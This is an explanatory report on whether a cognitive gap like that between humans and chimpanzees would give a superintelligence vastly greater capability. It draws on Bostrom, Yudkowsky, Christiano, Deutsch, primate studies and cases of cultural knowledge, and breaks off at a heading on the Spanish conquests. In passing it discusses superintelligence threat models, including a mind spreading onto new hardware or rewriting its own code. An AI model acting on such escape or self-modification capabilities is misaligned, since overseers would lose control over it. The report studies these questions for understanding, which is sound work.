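# How gaps in intelligence become gaps in capability, and whether a superintelligence could use ideas beyond human reach

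## The question, its terms and the main positions

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives that share a planet and its raw materials. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans have built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees have only sticks and stones, and their fate as a species depends largely on humans.

In this contrast, a fairly small biological difference went with a vast difference in power. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees might have a comparable advantage over humans, and might use technologies that no human could build or even understand. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, calls this inference "pretty compelling" but goes on to question the comparison. Whether and when anyone will build such a machine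 are separate questions.

### What the inference assumes

A cognitive gap is a difference between two agents in how well they learn, reason, represent and plan. A capability gap is a difference in what two agents can bring about in the world with the same physical resources. The resources have to be equal because a less intelligent agent with more resources can achieve more. The inference from a cognitive gap to a capability gap needs three premises, and the further claim that a superintelligence could use technologies humans could not understand needs a fourth.

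One premise is that cognition caused the human advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer most closely associated with the inference, acknowledges a difficulty with this premise. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) notes that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the Moon landing was partly due to numbers and language. He compares the problem to dividing up an investment portfolio's 20 per cent return, where the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned. The comparison is imperfect because the causes of human success depend on one another. Writing is of little use to an animal that cannot learn to read, and a single brilliant human without language or teachers would not work out how to use electricity.

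The inference also needs headroom, meaning the distance between present human performance in a domain and the best that physics and information allow. Noughts and crosses has none, since any attentive adult already plays perfectly. In other domains nobody knows how much there is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a blog essay on predicting world events, describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent on questions about sport and box-office takings. The simple models may already have been close to the limit, with the remaining error due to chance that no intellect could remove, or the markets may not be very good at forecasting. Headroom has to be estimated separately for each domain, because a large amount in engineering would be little evidence of headroom in elections.

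The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves for each increase in its cognitive ability, with other inputs held fixed. Returns could be very poor even if there is a great deal of headroom. Yudkowsky argues against this pessimistic case, but first explains the reasoning behind it. In many problems the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, so a steady gain in results takes exponentially more computing. If achievement grows as the base-10 logarithm of cognitive work, for example, going from one million units of work to ten million raises achievement from 6 to 7, and reaching 8 takes another ninety million units. An enormous cognitive gap would then produce only a modest capability gap.

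Yudkowsky's main evidence against such a curve is the fossil record, in which brains grew about fourfold over five million years and did not need to grow a hundredfold. But he separates two links in that record, from brain size to cognition and from cognition to reproductive success. Neither is quite the link from cognition to scientific or engineering results such as reactors, so the record rules out some pessimistic curves but does not measure the returns in those fields.

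The last premise is that some of what extra cognition makes possible could be beyond human understanding. The basic worry about power does not depend on this premise. A machine that made every discovery fifty years before human scientists did would be far more capable than them, even if they could fully understand each discovery after a lecture or two.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

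In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote the definition in their Alignment Forum entry on the term. By this definition, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

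In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom expects digital components to run about ten million times faster than neurons. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or living in a simulation.

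A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or when they organise better. The guide's example for comparing the two forms is finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one.

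The third form is quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on Bostrom's book, describes it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a system could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains the idea by analogy with the differences between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. This makes it the hardest of the three forms to pin down, because nobody has as clear a sense of what ten times the quality would mean as they do of ten times the speed or ten times the members.

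Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at from the start, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the other two. For example, a fast enough society of human-like minds could presumably design a qualitatively better mind, if such a mind is possible.

The ape comparison is mostly about the quality of intelligence, since a sped-up chimpanzee presumably still couldn't do algebra. For the same reason, some of the people who expect most from superintelligence put little weight on speed. Yudkowsky remarks that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons, and he would not count sped-up humans as superintelligences, although Bostrom's classification does.

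### Four ways for an idea to be out of reach

"Beyond human understanding" covers several quite different situations, and it is easy to start with a weak one and end up assuming a strong one. The scale below separates them. It was devised for this report, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

1. Not yet thought of. Nobody has had the idea, but people would grasp it once somebody told them. Natural selection was like this before Darwin and Wallace.
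2. Not recognisable as a solution when shown. People can inspect the whole thing and still not see that it would work. An eleventh-century metalworker with a complete drawing of a radio could copy every part of it and would have no reason to expect a voice to come out.
3. Unlearnable in practice. The idea is too long or too complex for a human to master within the time and memory available. Reading a proof of a billion steps at one step per second, without sleep, would take nearly 32 years.
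4. Unlearnable in principle. A human could not grasp the idea whatever the time, teaching or tools. Yudkowsky's example for chimpanzees is the number thirty-seven, which he thinks they cannot represent at all. Whether anything stands to humans as thirty-seven stands to chimpanzees is a matter of dispute.

Where an idea falls depends on who is considering it. The metalworker could have learned how a radio works, given some years and a good physics teacher, so he lacked knowledge rather than mental ability.

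The line between "in practice" and "in principle" is much harder to draw. Yudkowsky thinks some people could probably never understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could still simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. Yudkowsky thinks they still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be on the tape and not in their head. Someone who counts the tape as one more tool, like a notebook, may disagree.

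The four grades also call for different evidence. If a machine finds something that experts had missed and now teach to their students, that is good evidence that humans had not yet thought of the idea, but no evidence for any grade further down the list. For the last grade, ideas that humans cannot learn even in principle, nobody can give a clear example, because any idea a human could lay out and explain would not qualify. The argument there has to be indirect, from other animals or from the theory of computation.

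An idea's power also need not match how hard it is to understand. A billion-step proof might settle a question whose answer is of no use to anyone, while an idea that fits in one sentence might be worth a fortune.

### Four positions

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, expect that intelligence can rise far above the human level and that the increase would bring good returns in capability. Yudkowsky finds it amazing that brains which evolved to make bows and arrows can program computers at all, and he takes most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads as a fair sign of how poorly evolution designed those brains for the job. He accepts that humans crossed important thresholds, such as language, but doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. In their book's online supplement,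 under the heading *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no and grant that greater intelligence may run into bottlenecks, but they still think a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees could open above humans. Bostrom says nobody knows how intelligent a machine could become, but he is confident that machines can go far beyond biological brains. Yudkowsky thinks the gains would probably include molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which molecular machines build products atom by atom.

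The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the ape comparison is misleading, because human power comes more from accumulated culture than from the individual brain. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he identifies two "zero-to-one" differences between the species: symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves. He uses the term because a species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and later gains are refinements. He says both differences developed gradually among humans who presumably already had much the same potential to learn as people today. If he is right, the premise that cognition caused the human advantage is at best half true. Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson against the fourth premise. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already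 know a good deal about minds in general. Yudkowsky also attributes to Hanson the view that a single AI would matter little compared with an economy of billions of people, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could have thoughts that humans are unable to think. He holds that humans are universal explainers, his term for beings that can come to understand anything that can be explained. The LessWrong essay *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* attributes the claim to the third chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he bases it on the theory of computation, arguing that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so a human brain with enough speed and memory can think whatever an artificial mind can. He adds that technology can equalise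 speed and memory. On this view, Bostrom's quality form is only a matter of differences in these, and the fourth grade of the scale is empty for humans.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mainly dispute the returns to intelligence, arguing that the limit on capability lies outside the mind. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and proposes talking instead about power, the ability to modify one's environment, which humans have gained through technology while their biology hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that useful knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and a society can run only so many of those. The program AlphaZero learned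 chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades to go through a similar loop of practice and improvement, because safety on real roads limited how fast each round could be scaled up.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has much room to surpass humans in some domains. They predict, for example, that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. As of mid-2026, AI and human forecasters were about level. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions on events such as elections, and an AI system from Preseen came third. The post treats this as a statistical tie because of how much luck is involved. The post's guess is that another year or two will show whether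 AI levels off near the best human forecasters or goes well past them.

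## Humans and chimpanzees

### How far apart the two species are

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated at least seven or eight million years ago, as estimated in *Generation times in wild chimpanzees and gorillas suggest earlier divergence times in great ape and human evolution* (Langergraber and colleagues, 2012). Other estimates put the split a million or two years later. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports about 35 million single-letter differences between the two genomes, a little over 1 per cent of the letters that line up.

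The brains differ more. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay comparing the intelligence of animals, people and machines, puts chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500 cubic centimetres. In a sample of 46 adult men, brain size ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres.

Counting neurons makes the difference look smaller. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (Azevedo et al., 2009) estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, based on breaking down four men's brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting samples of it. About 16 billion of those neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in planning and language. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins et al., 2016) found 3.7 billion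 neurons in half of a chimpanzee's cortex. Doubling that gives 7.4 billion, so a human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, although a sample of one chimpanzee is weak evidence for the species.

None of these figures measures the cognitive gap itself, and it isn't clear what would. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points, against 2). Alexander says he doesn't know which comparison to use, and the choice determines whether humans look like slightly improved apes or like something far outside the animal range.

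Humans also take longer to grow up than chimpanzees. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) gives an average age at first birth of nearly 20 for women in foraging societies and about 14 for wild chimpanzees. Humans spend much of that extra time learning from adults, so it is hard to compare the "natural" abilities of a grown human and a grown ape.

### Apes and children on the same tests

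Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) avoided part of this difficulty by testing very young children. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution somebody had just demonstrated or following a pointing hand to the right container.

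On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right, and both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start out with better skills for learning from other people, rather than with more of every ability, and that much of the remaining human advantage develops from those skills.

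Other primatologists thought the comparison was unfair. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the children were tested by a member of their own species with a parent beside them, while the apes had to read the gestures of a different species. The same humans ran the physical tests, on which the chimpanzees did well, so general unease with the experimenters can't explain the result. But a human's pointing hand is harder for an ape to read than for a child, which may explain some of the social gap.

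The children's age also limits what the physical scores can show. The two species were level on these tasks at one point in human development. A ten-year-old would presumably beat any chimpanzee at reasoning about quantities, but would also have had many more years of brain growth and teaching, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

On one memory task, a chimpanzee seemed to do much better than adult humans. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a test of Ayumu, a young male who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. The task was to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds,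 which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students' score fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu's stayed near 80.

But the students had practiced far less than Ayumu. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, trained two people on the task until they did as well as he did. Cook and Wilson (2010) got a similar result in *Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?* So the claim that chimpanzees are better at this task has not held up. It is still striking that they do about as well as humans. If intelligence were a single scale with humans far above chimpanzees, we would expect humans to do better at almost everything.

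### Whether chimpanzees build on one another's knowledge

Wild chimpanzees have technology. They fish for termites by pushing a stem into the mound and pulling it out with the insects attached. According to the University of Oxford's *Research into chimpanzee ‘engineers’ has implications for understanding human technological evolution*, they choose their materials by mechanical properties. Communities up to 5,000 kilometres from Gombe, a research site in Tanzania, use plants of the same genus for the job. But habits vary from place to place. An essay in Inference describes the chimpanzees of Bossou, in Guinea, who eat termites as they emerge but have never been seen using tools to reach those inside the mound.

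Cumulative culture goes beyond local habits. It is knowledge and technique that build up over generations until no individual could reinvent them. For a long time, many researchers thought only humans had it. They suspected that a clever chimpanzee could work out any chimpanzee skill for itself, and that seeing others do it only sped up the learning.

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen et al., 2024) describes an experiment in Zambia with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all. Both groups had access to a puzzle box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None of them managed it in three months. The experimenters then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. The pattern of who learned after whom was consistent with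 learning by watching.

So chimpanzees can learn from others what they failed to discover themselves. They may also have done this in the wild. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram et al., 2024) compared tool use across Africa with genetic traces of past migration. Simple techniques were widespread, but the most complex ones, which need several tools in sequence, tended to occur in populations that migration had linked. Some chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo, for example, drive a stout stick into the ground to reach a buried termite nest, then fray the end of a plant stem with their teeth and thread it down the hole. The correlation between migration and complex tool use can't show how these techniques developed, but it is what we would expect if inventions had spread from group to group and chimpanzees had added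 to them along the way.

Chimpanzees can discover only so much unaided. In another set of trials, eleven chimpanzees had stones, a reason to want a sharp edge and plenty of opportunity, but none made or used a stone flake. Bonobos and an orangutan had done so in earlier experiments, but those apes had grown up among people and seen demonstrations.

*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) reviews evidence that other animals also copy accurately and build on earlier changes, and concludes that neither ability can explain human dominance. It argues that human culture is distinctive because it has no obvious end point. Chimpanzees can improve a termite-fishing technique, but it remains a way of getting termites, whereas human techniques keep leading to new kinds of technique. Morgan and Feldman offer only a hypothesis about which mental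 abilities make this possible. If they are right, the important difference between humans and chimpanzees could be hard to repeat between a superintelligence and humans, because a culture that is already open-ended can speed up or spread but can't become open-ended again.

### Yudkowsky's argument about returns

Yudkowsky's argument rests on the biological closeness of humans and chimpanzees. If evolution, a slow and blind process, produced such a difference in power through a modest change, then the returns to cognition must have been high. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* develops this argument in more detail than the usual one-sentence comparison.

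Yudkowsky argues that most of the improvement from ape to human intelligence must have been in how the brain works, rather than in its size. Humans descend from something like *Australopithecus*, an upright African ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging that brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much faster. The growth in size is still a clue, because the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

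Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the species should evolve smaller brains and save the energy. In the human line, however, brains grew as their design improved, so extra tissue must have become more beneficial. This would not have happened if extra tissue had added hardly any cognition, or if extra cognition had added hardly any offspring.

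His other main argument comes from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage a tenth as large, the chance drops to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years at 25 years each. If each improvement to the brain had given only a tenth of the advantage of the one before, progress would soon have all but stopped. Since brains continued to improve, the later improvements must still have given a worthwhile reproductive advantage.

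Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. This is roughly the situation with poison, which a great many species use without any of them being far ahead. In intelligence, however, humans are far ahead of every other species.

Yudkowsky himself raises an objection to this. Competition among early humans probably depended more and more on brains, so natural selection may have worked on brains much harder than it does in chimpanzees. In that case, humans gained a lot because selection was strong, and the returns might have been only steady. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility but argues that it doesn't imply steeply falling returns, since each mutation still had to give enough reproductive advantage to spread. He allows a partial exception for sexual selection, where being slightly cleverer than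 one's rivals could bring many more offspring without much more ability to do anything else.

The argument works quite well against the view that returns to intelligence collapsed somewhere between apes and humans. It is weakest at the human end of the range, which is the end nearest to superintelligence. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent times. He even thinks it plausible that the reproductive benefit of further cognition has levelled off. Difficult births may be one reason brains stopped growing, since a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and computers have no such limit. But this doesn't show that returns to intelligence continue above the human level. There, he relies partly on a different argument, that nobody knows of a reason why intelligence should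 become much harder to improve at exactly the level humans happen to have reached.

### Christiano's reply about what evolution was selecting

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the human case is a poor guide to how sudden AI "takeoff" will be, meaning the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. He was responding to people who expect a sudden takeoff because the human rise was sudden by evolutionary standards. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reasoning and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

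Christiano argues that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for doing science or making technology. Their daily problems have little to do with either, so it shouldn't be surprising if a fairly simple change would make them far better at both. Natural selection would have been unlikely to favour that change, because it doesn't act on future benefits. Accumulated knowledge benefits a group of humans enormously, but passing knowledge on does very little to increase an individual's number of offspring. When a process optimises one quantity, it usually improves gradually, while others can jump as a side effect. Technological ability was a side effect in apes. AI companies constantly select their systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more smoothly.

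In a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the essay, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agrees that evolution did not select chimpanzees for engineering, but points out that it did not select humans for it either. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and other skills that our ancestors never practised, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours could do all of it. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so he argues that some small changes in the design of a mind must open up many fields at once. He thinks AI developers could also stumble on such a change, whatever they are selecting for. In his view, Christiano shows only that human evolution and AI development differ, then assumes without argument that AI progress will be smooth.

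Ngo is less sure of either side. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. The second figure is low because AI researchers neglected neural networks, which now underlie most of the field, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. If people can overlook an idea like that, progress in AI may also come in jumps.

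He also considers a reason why culture might take off abruptly even if evolution had been selecting for it all along. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure in a chain of learners comes, on average, at the tenth copy; at 95 per cent, it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives, and the same gain has a larger effect as copying approaches perfection. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replied that skills differ in difficulty, so the number of skills a species can keep alive might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point.

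In the same comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defends Christiano with a hypothetical example of a physicist who has picked up a lot of mathematics and then starts to learn abstract algebra. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the physicist had been working on something else until then. Shah and Ngo disagree about what would happen if somebody bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had got furthest towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than that of humans, while Ngo leans slightly the other way.

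Christiano disputes how suddenly machines will become powerful much more than what happens after that. He writes that the main disagreement is about the period before superintelligent AI exists. His reply even depends on the claim that a simple change to an ape could greatly increase its technological ability, so he and Yudkowsky agree that a small cognitive gap can produce a large capability gap. The reply is a stronger argument against using humanity's rise to measure a rate of return. If natural selection mostly favored traits other than technological ability, then dividing the growth in human power by the amount of selection doesn't show what the same effort would achieve if it were aimed directly at that ability.

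### Other species and the evidence for a threshold

The evidence so far comes only from humans and chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no sign that cleverer animals generally have power over less clever ones that live alongside them. Chimpanzees share their forests with leopards and are surely better at solving problems, but they don't control the leopards or reshape the forest to keep them out, and leopards kill them fairly often. The post claims no expertise and invites corrections, but the leopard example is hard to dispute.

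Elephants also don't fit a simple rule linking brain size to capability. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one, three times the human total. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, fewer than in a chimpanzee's. This may be why elephants are less capable than humans, but the explanation depends heavily on choosing cortical neurons as the measure after already knowing which species is more capable.

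The leopard example does not refute the idea that more cognition brings more capability when everything else is equal, because a leopard has teeth, claws and much more muscle for hunting. But it does count against a smooth law by which every increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in power. The post suggests a dividing line below which intelligence is one useful trait among many, and can matter less than a strong bite, and above which it can outweigh almost everything else.

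People who accept the dividing line disagree about where it is. Commenters under the post place it at the first weapons that kill at a distance, at stored food and artificial shelter, or at the ability to pass on knowledge. The last would make culture the main cause of human power. All three proposals could be partly right, since each development would make the others more valuable.

A threshold is harder to extrapolate to superintelligence than a smooth law, whose slope could be measured among animals and extended upwards. If there is a threshold, the human case proves that a mind not very different from an ape's can end up with vastly more power, so nobody can claim that biology or physics forbids it. But it doesn't show whether there are more thresholds, or how many. The post calls this "a genuinely open question" and says there is no good reason for anyone to be, say, 90 per cent confident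 that such a divide lies between humans and future machines.

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the human gain was a one-off, and gives a simple model in which it would be. In the model, a society's achievements depend on how well its members can combine their thinking, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and going from 0 to 1 per cent might matter more than going from 1 to 99. A thousand individuals who share a little could then outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who share a little. Humans would already have had the big gain, and a machine that communicates perfectly would be only a modest improvement. His best counterexample is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, when the main threshold was supposedly behind us, and still seems to have brought a larger gain than either.

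Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI can't repeat the particular jump humans made. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Once human ancestors could pass on what they had learned, that knowledge accumulated over generations and became a huge source of improvement. AI systems already train on the written knowledge of billions of people, and developers can keep what a system has learned. If this explains the human jump, AI has no comparable gain left to make from preserving what is learned. Pope's argument doesn't cover gains without precedent in human history. Yudkowsky names some of these, including a mind's ability to rewrite its own code or spread onto new hardware whenever it needs to.

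## People with the same brains and different knowledge

Groups of people with about the same native ability have often differed enormously in what they could do. If knowledge alone can produce such gaps, much of the gap between humans and apes might come from knowledge too, and a cleverer mind without that knowledge might not be able to do very much.

### The Burke and Wills expedition

In 1860 Robert Burke led a lavishly funded expedition to cross Australia from south to north. *A Cultural Species* (Henrich, 2008) uses the expedition's fate to argue that humans survive mainly by learning from one another. Burke and three companions, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray, set off from a base camp at Cooper's Creek with camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They reached the swamps of the north coast after eight weeks. On the way back they ran short of food and began to eat their animals,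 and Gray died. When the other three got back to the base camp in April 1861, their support party had just left.

They tried to walk to an outpost 240 kilometres to the south, failed for lack of water and turned back to the creek. The Yandruwandha people who lived there had plenty of fish, but the explorers couldn't work out how to catch any. The Yandruwandha also made bread from nardoo, a small fern whose hard spore cases lie on the dry mud after the plant dies. Wills thought it grew on trees and spent part of a day looking for one. A week later King spotted the spore cases on the ground, and the men thought they were saved. They gathered and pounded nardoo for about six weeks and grew steadily weaker. Near the end Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness. He and Burke died soon afterwards.

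Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1, which it needs to use the energy in food. Accounts of the local method of preparing it differ a little. A chapter by the anthropologist Philip Clarke, reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023), lists pounding, rinsing and baking into cakes. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* says the Yandruwandha roasted the spores first and then ground the flour with water, and State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* attributes the explorers' mistake to not soaking it. Chemists did not identify vitamin B1 until the twentieth century, so the people who made the bread safely can't have known why their method worked, and Wills could not have reasoned his way to the method.

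The explorers had other problems besides their ignorance of nardoo. They were already exhausted, and Burke disliked depending on people he thought inferior. He once refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. Other Europeans on the same expedition did better with local help. Two messengers, Lyons and McPherson, got lost, and their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them in the care of local people while he went back for a rescue party. The two men lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour and survived. King survived too, after he joined a Yandruwandha band whose women gave him nardoo every day. He also knew useful things that his hosts did not. He shot birds for them and treated a woman's infected arm with silver nitrate.

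The preparation of nardoo was out of the explorers' reach only in the weakest sense, that they had not yet thought of it. Any of them could have learned it in an afternoon from somebody willing to show them.

Henrich also compares two African peoples who hunt with poisoned arrows. The San of the Kalahari make their poison from beetle larvae that they dig up near corkwood bushes. The Hadza of Tanzania have plenty of corkwood bushes around them but make their poison from plants, and their bows are at least twice as long. Henrich thinks nobody can tell whether each group's kit is the best one for its surroundings, but he points out that hunters in both groups learn what their elders do rather than testing beetles, seeds and branches to find out.

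### Tasmania and the population model

Tasmania raises the opposite possibility, that a people can lose techniques it once had. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost some of the missing tools and had never developed others. The best evidence of loss comes from bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

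Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and explains the losses by the number of people learning from one another. In his model, *N* people practise a skill, such as making nets, and each has a score *z* for how well they do it. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few end up better, through luck or a fortunate mistake. Henrich represents the spread of results by a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose shape depends on α and β. α is how far the most common result falls below the score of the person copied, and is large for skills that are hard to copy. β is how widely the results vary.

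In a group of *N* people, the best one is about β ln *N* above the average, so copying the best pulls the average up. But a typical copy is worse than the original, which pulls it down again. Averaged over all learners, the shortfall is α − εβ, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. The change in average skill from one round of learning to the next is the gain minus the loss:

Δ*z̄* = β ln *N* − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

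Average skill therefore rises only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − ε).

If β is 1, a hard skill with an α of 8 improves by about 0.87 per round among 4,000 learners but declines by about 0.52 per round among 1,000. An easier skill with an α of 6 improves in both groups, though more slowly in the smaller one. So a shrinking population should lose its most complicated techniques and keep or even refine its simple ones, until the remaining techniques are simple enough for that number of people to sustain. The Tasmanian record fits this fairly well, since stone tools became somewhat finer over the same millennia in which bone tools disappeared.

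Some archaeologists suggest instead that the Tasmanians gave up some tools and practices because they no longer needed them. Grease and ochre on the skin may have protected them from the weather better than clothes did, and seals and seabirds may have made fishing not worth the effort. Henrich replies that Tierra del Fuego is colder still and offered much the same food, yet its people fished, sewed robes and made bone-tipped arrows in a process of 14 steps. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with the South American mainland. The evidence that the Tasmanians ever fished is uncertain, because the fish bones in their caves may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich accepts that they may never have fished, but this would not explain the loss of their bone tools.

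The objections to the model itself are harder to answer. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, points out that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed and how selectively people learn. In the basic version, every learner on an island nearly the size of Ireland finds and copies the single best practitioner. If people actually copied the best of the thirty or so they knew, the size of the whole population would matter much less. Henrich defends this assumption by noting that European practices spread quickly among the Tasmanians, which suggests that the island was well connected. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, part of a running dispute with Henrich, argues that data on hunter-gatherers contradict models of this type, which predict more complex tools in larger populations. Henrich also has no measured values of α and β for any real tool.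 He hopes that experiments will supply them, but until then the model can be made to fit almost any particular loss by assuming that the skill was hard.

The archaeological evidence that bone tools disappeared from Tasmania is much stronger than the evidence that a small population caused the loss. But none of the proposed explanations requires the Tasmanians to have become less intelligent, and they kept improving their stone tools.

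### The Spanish conquests

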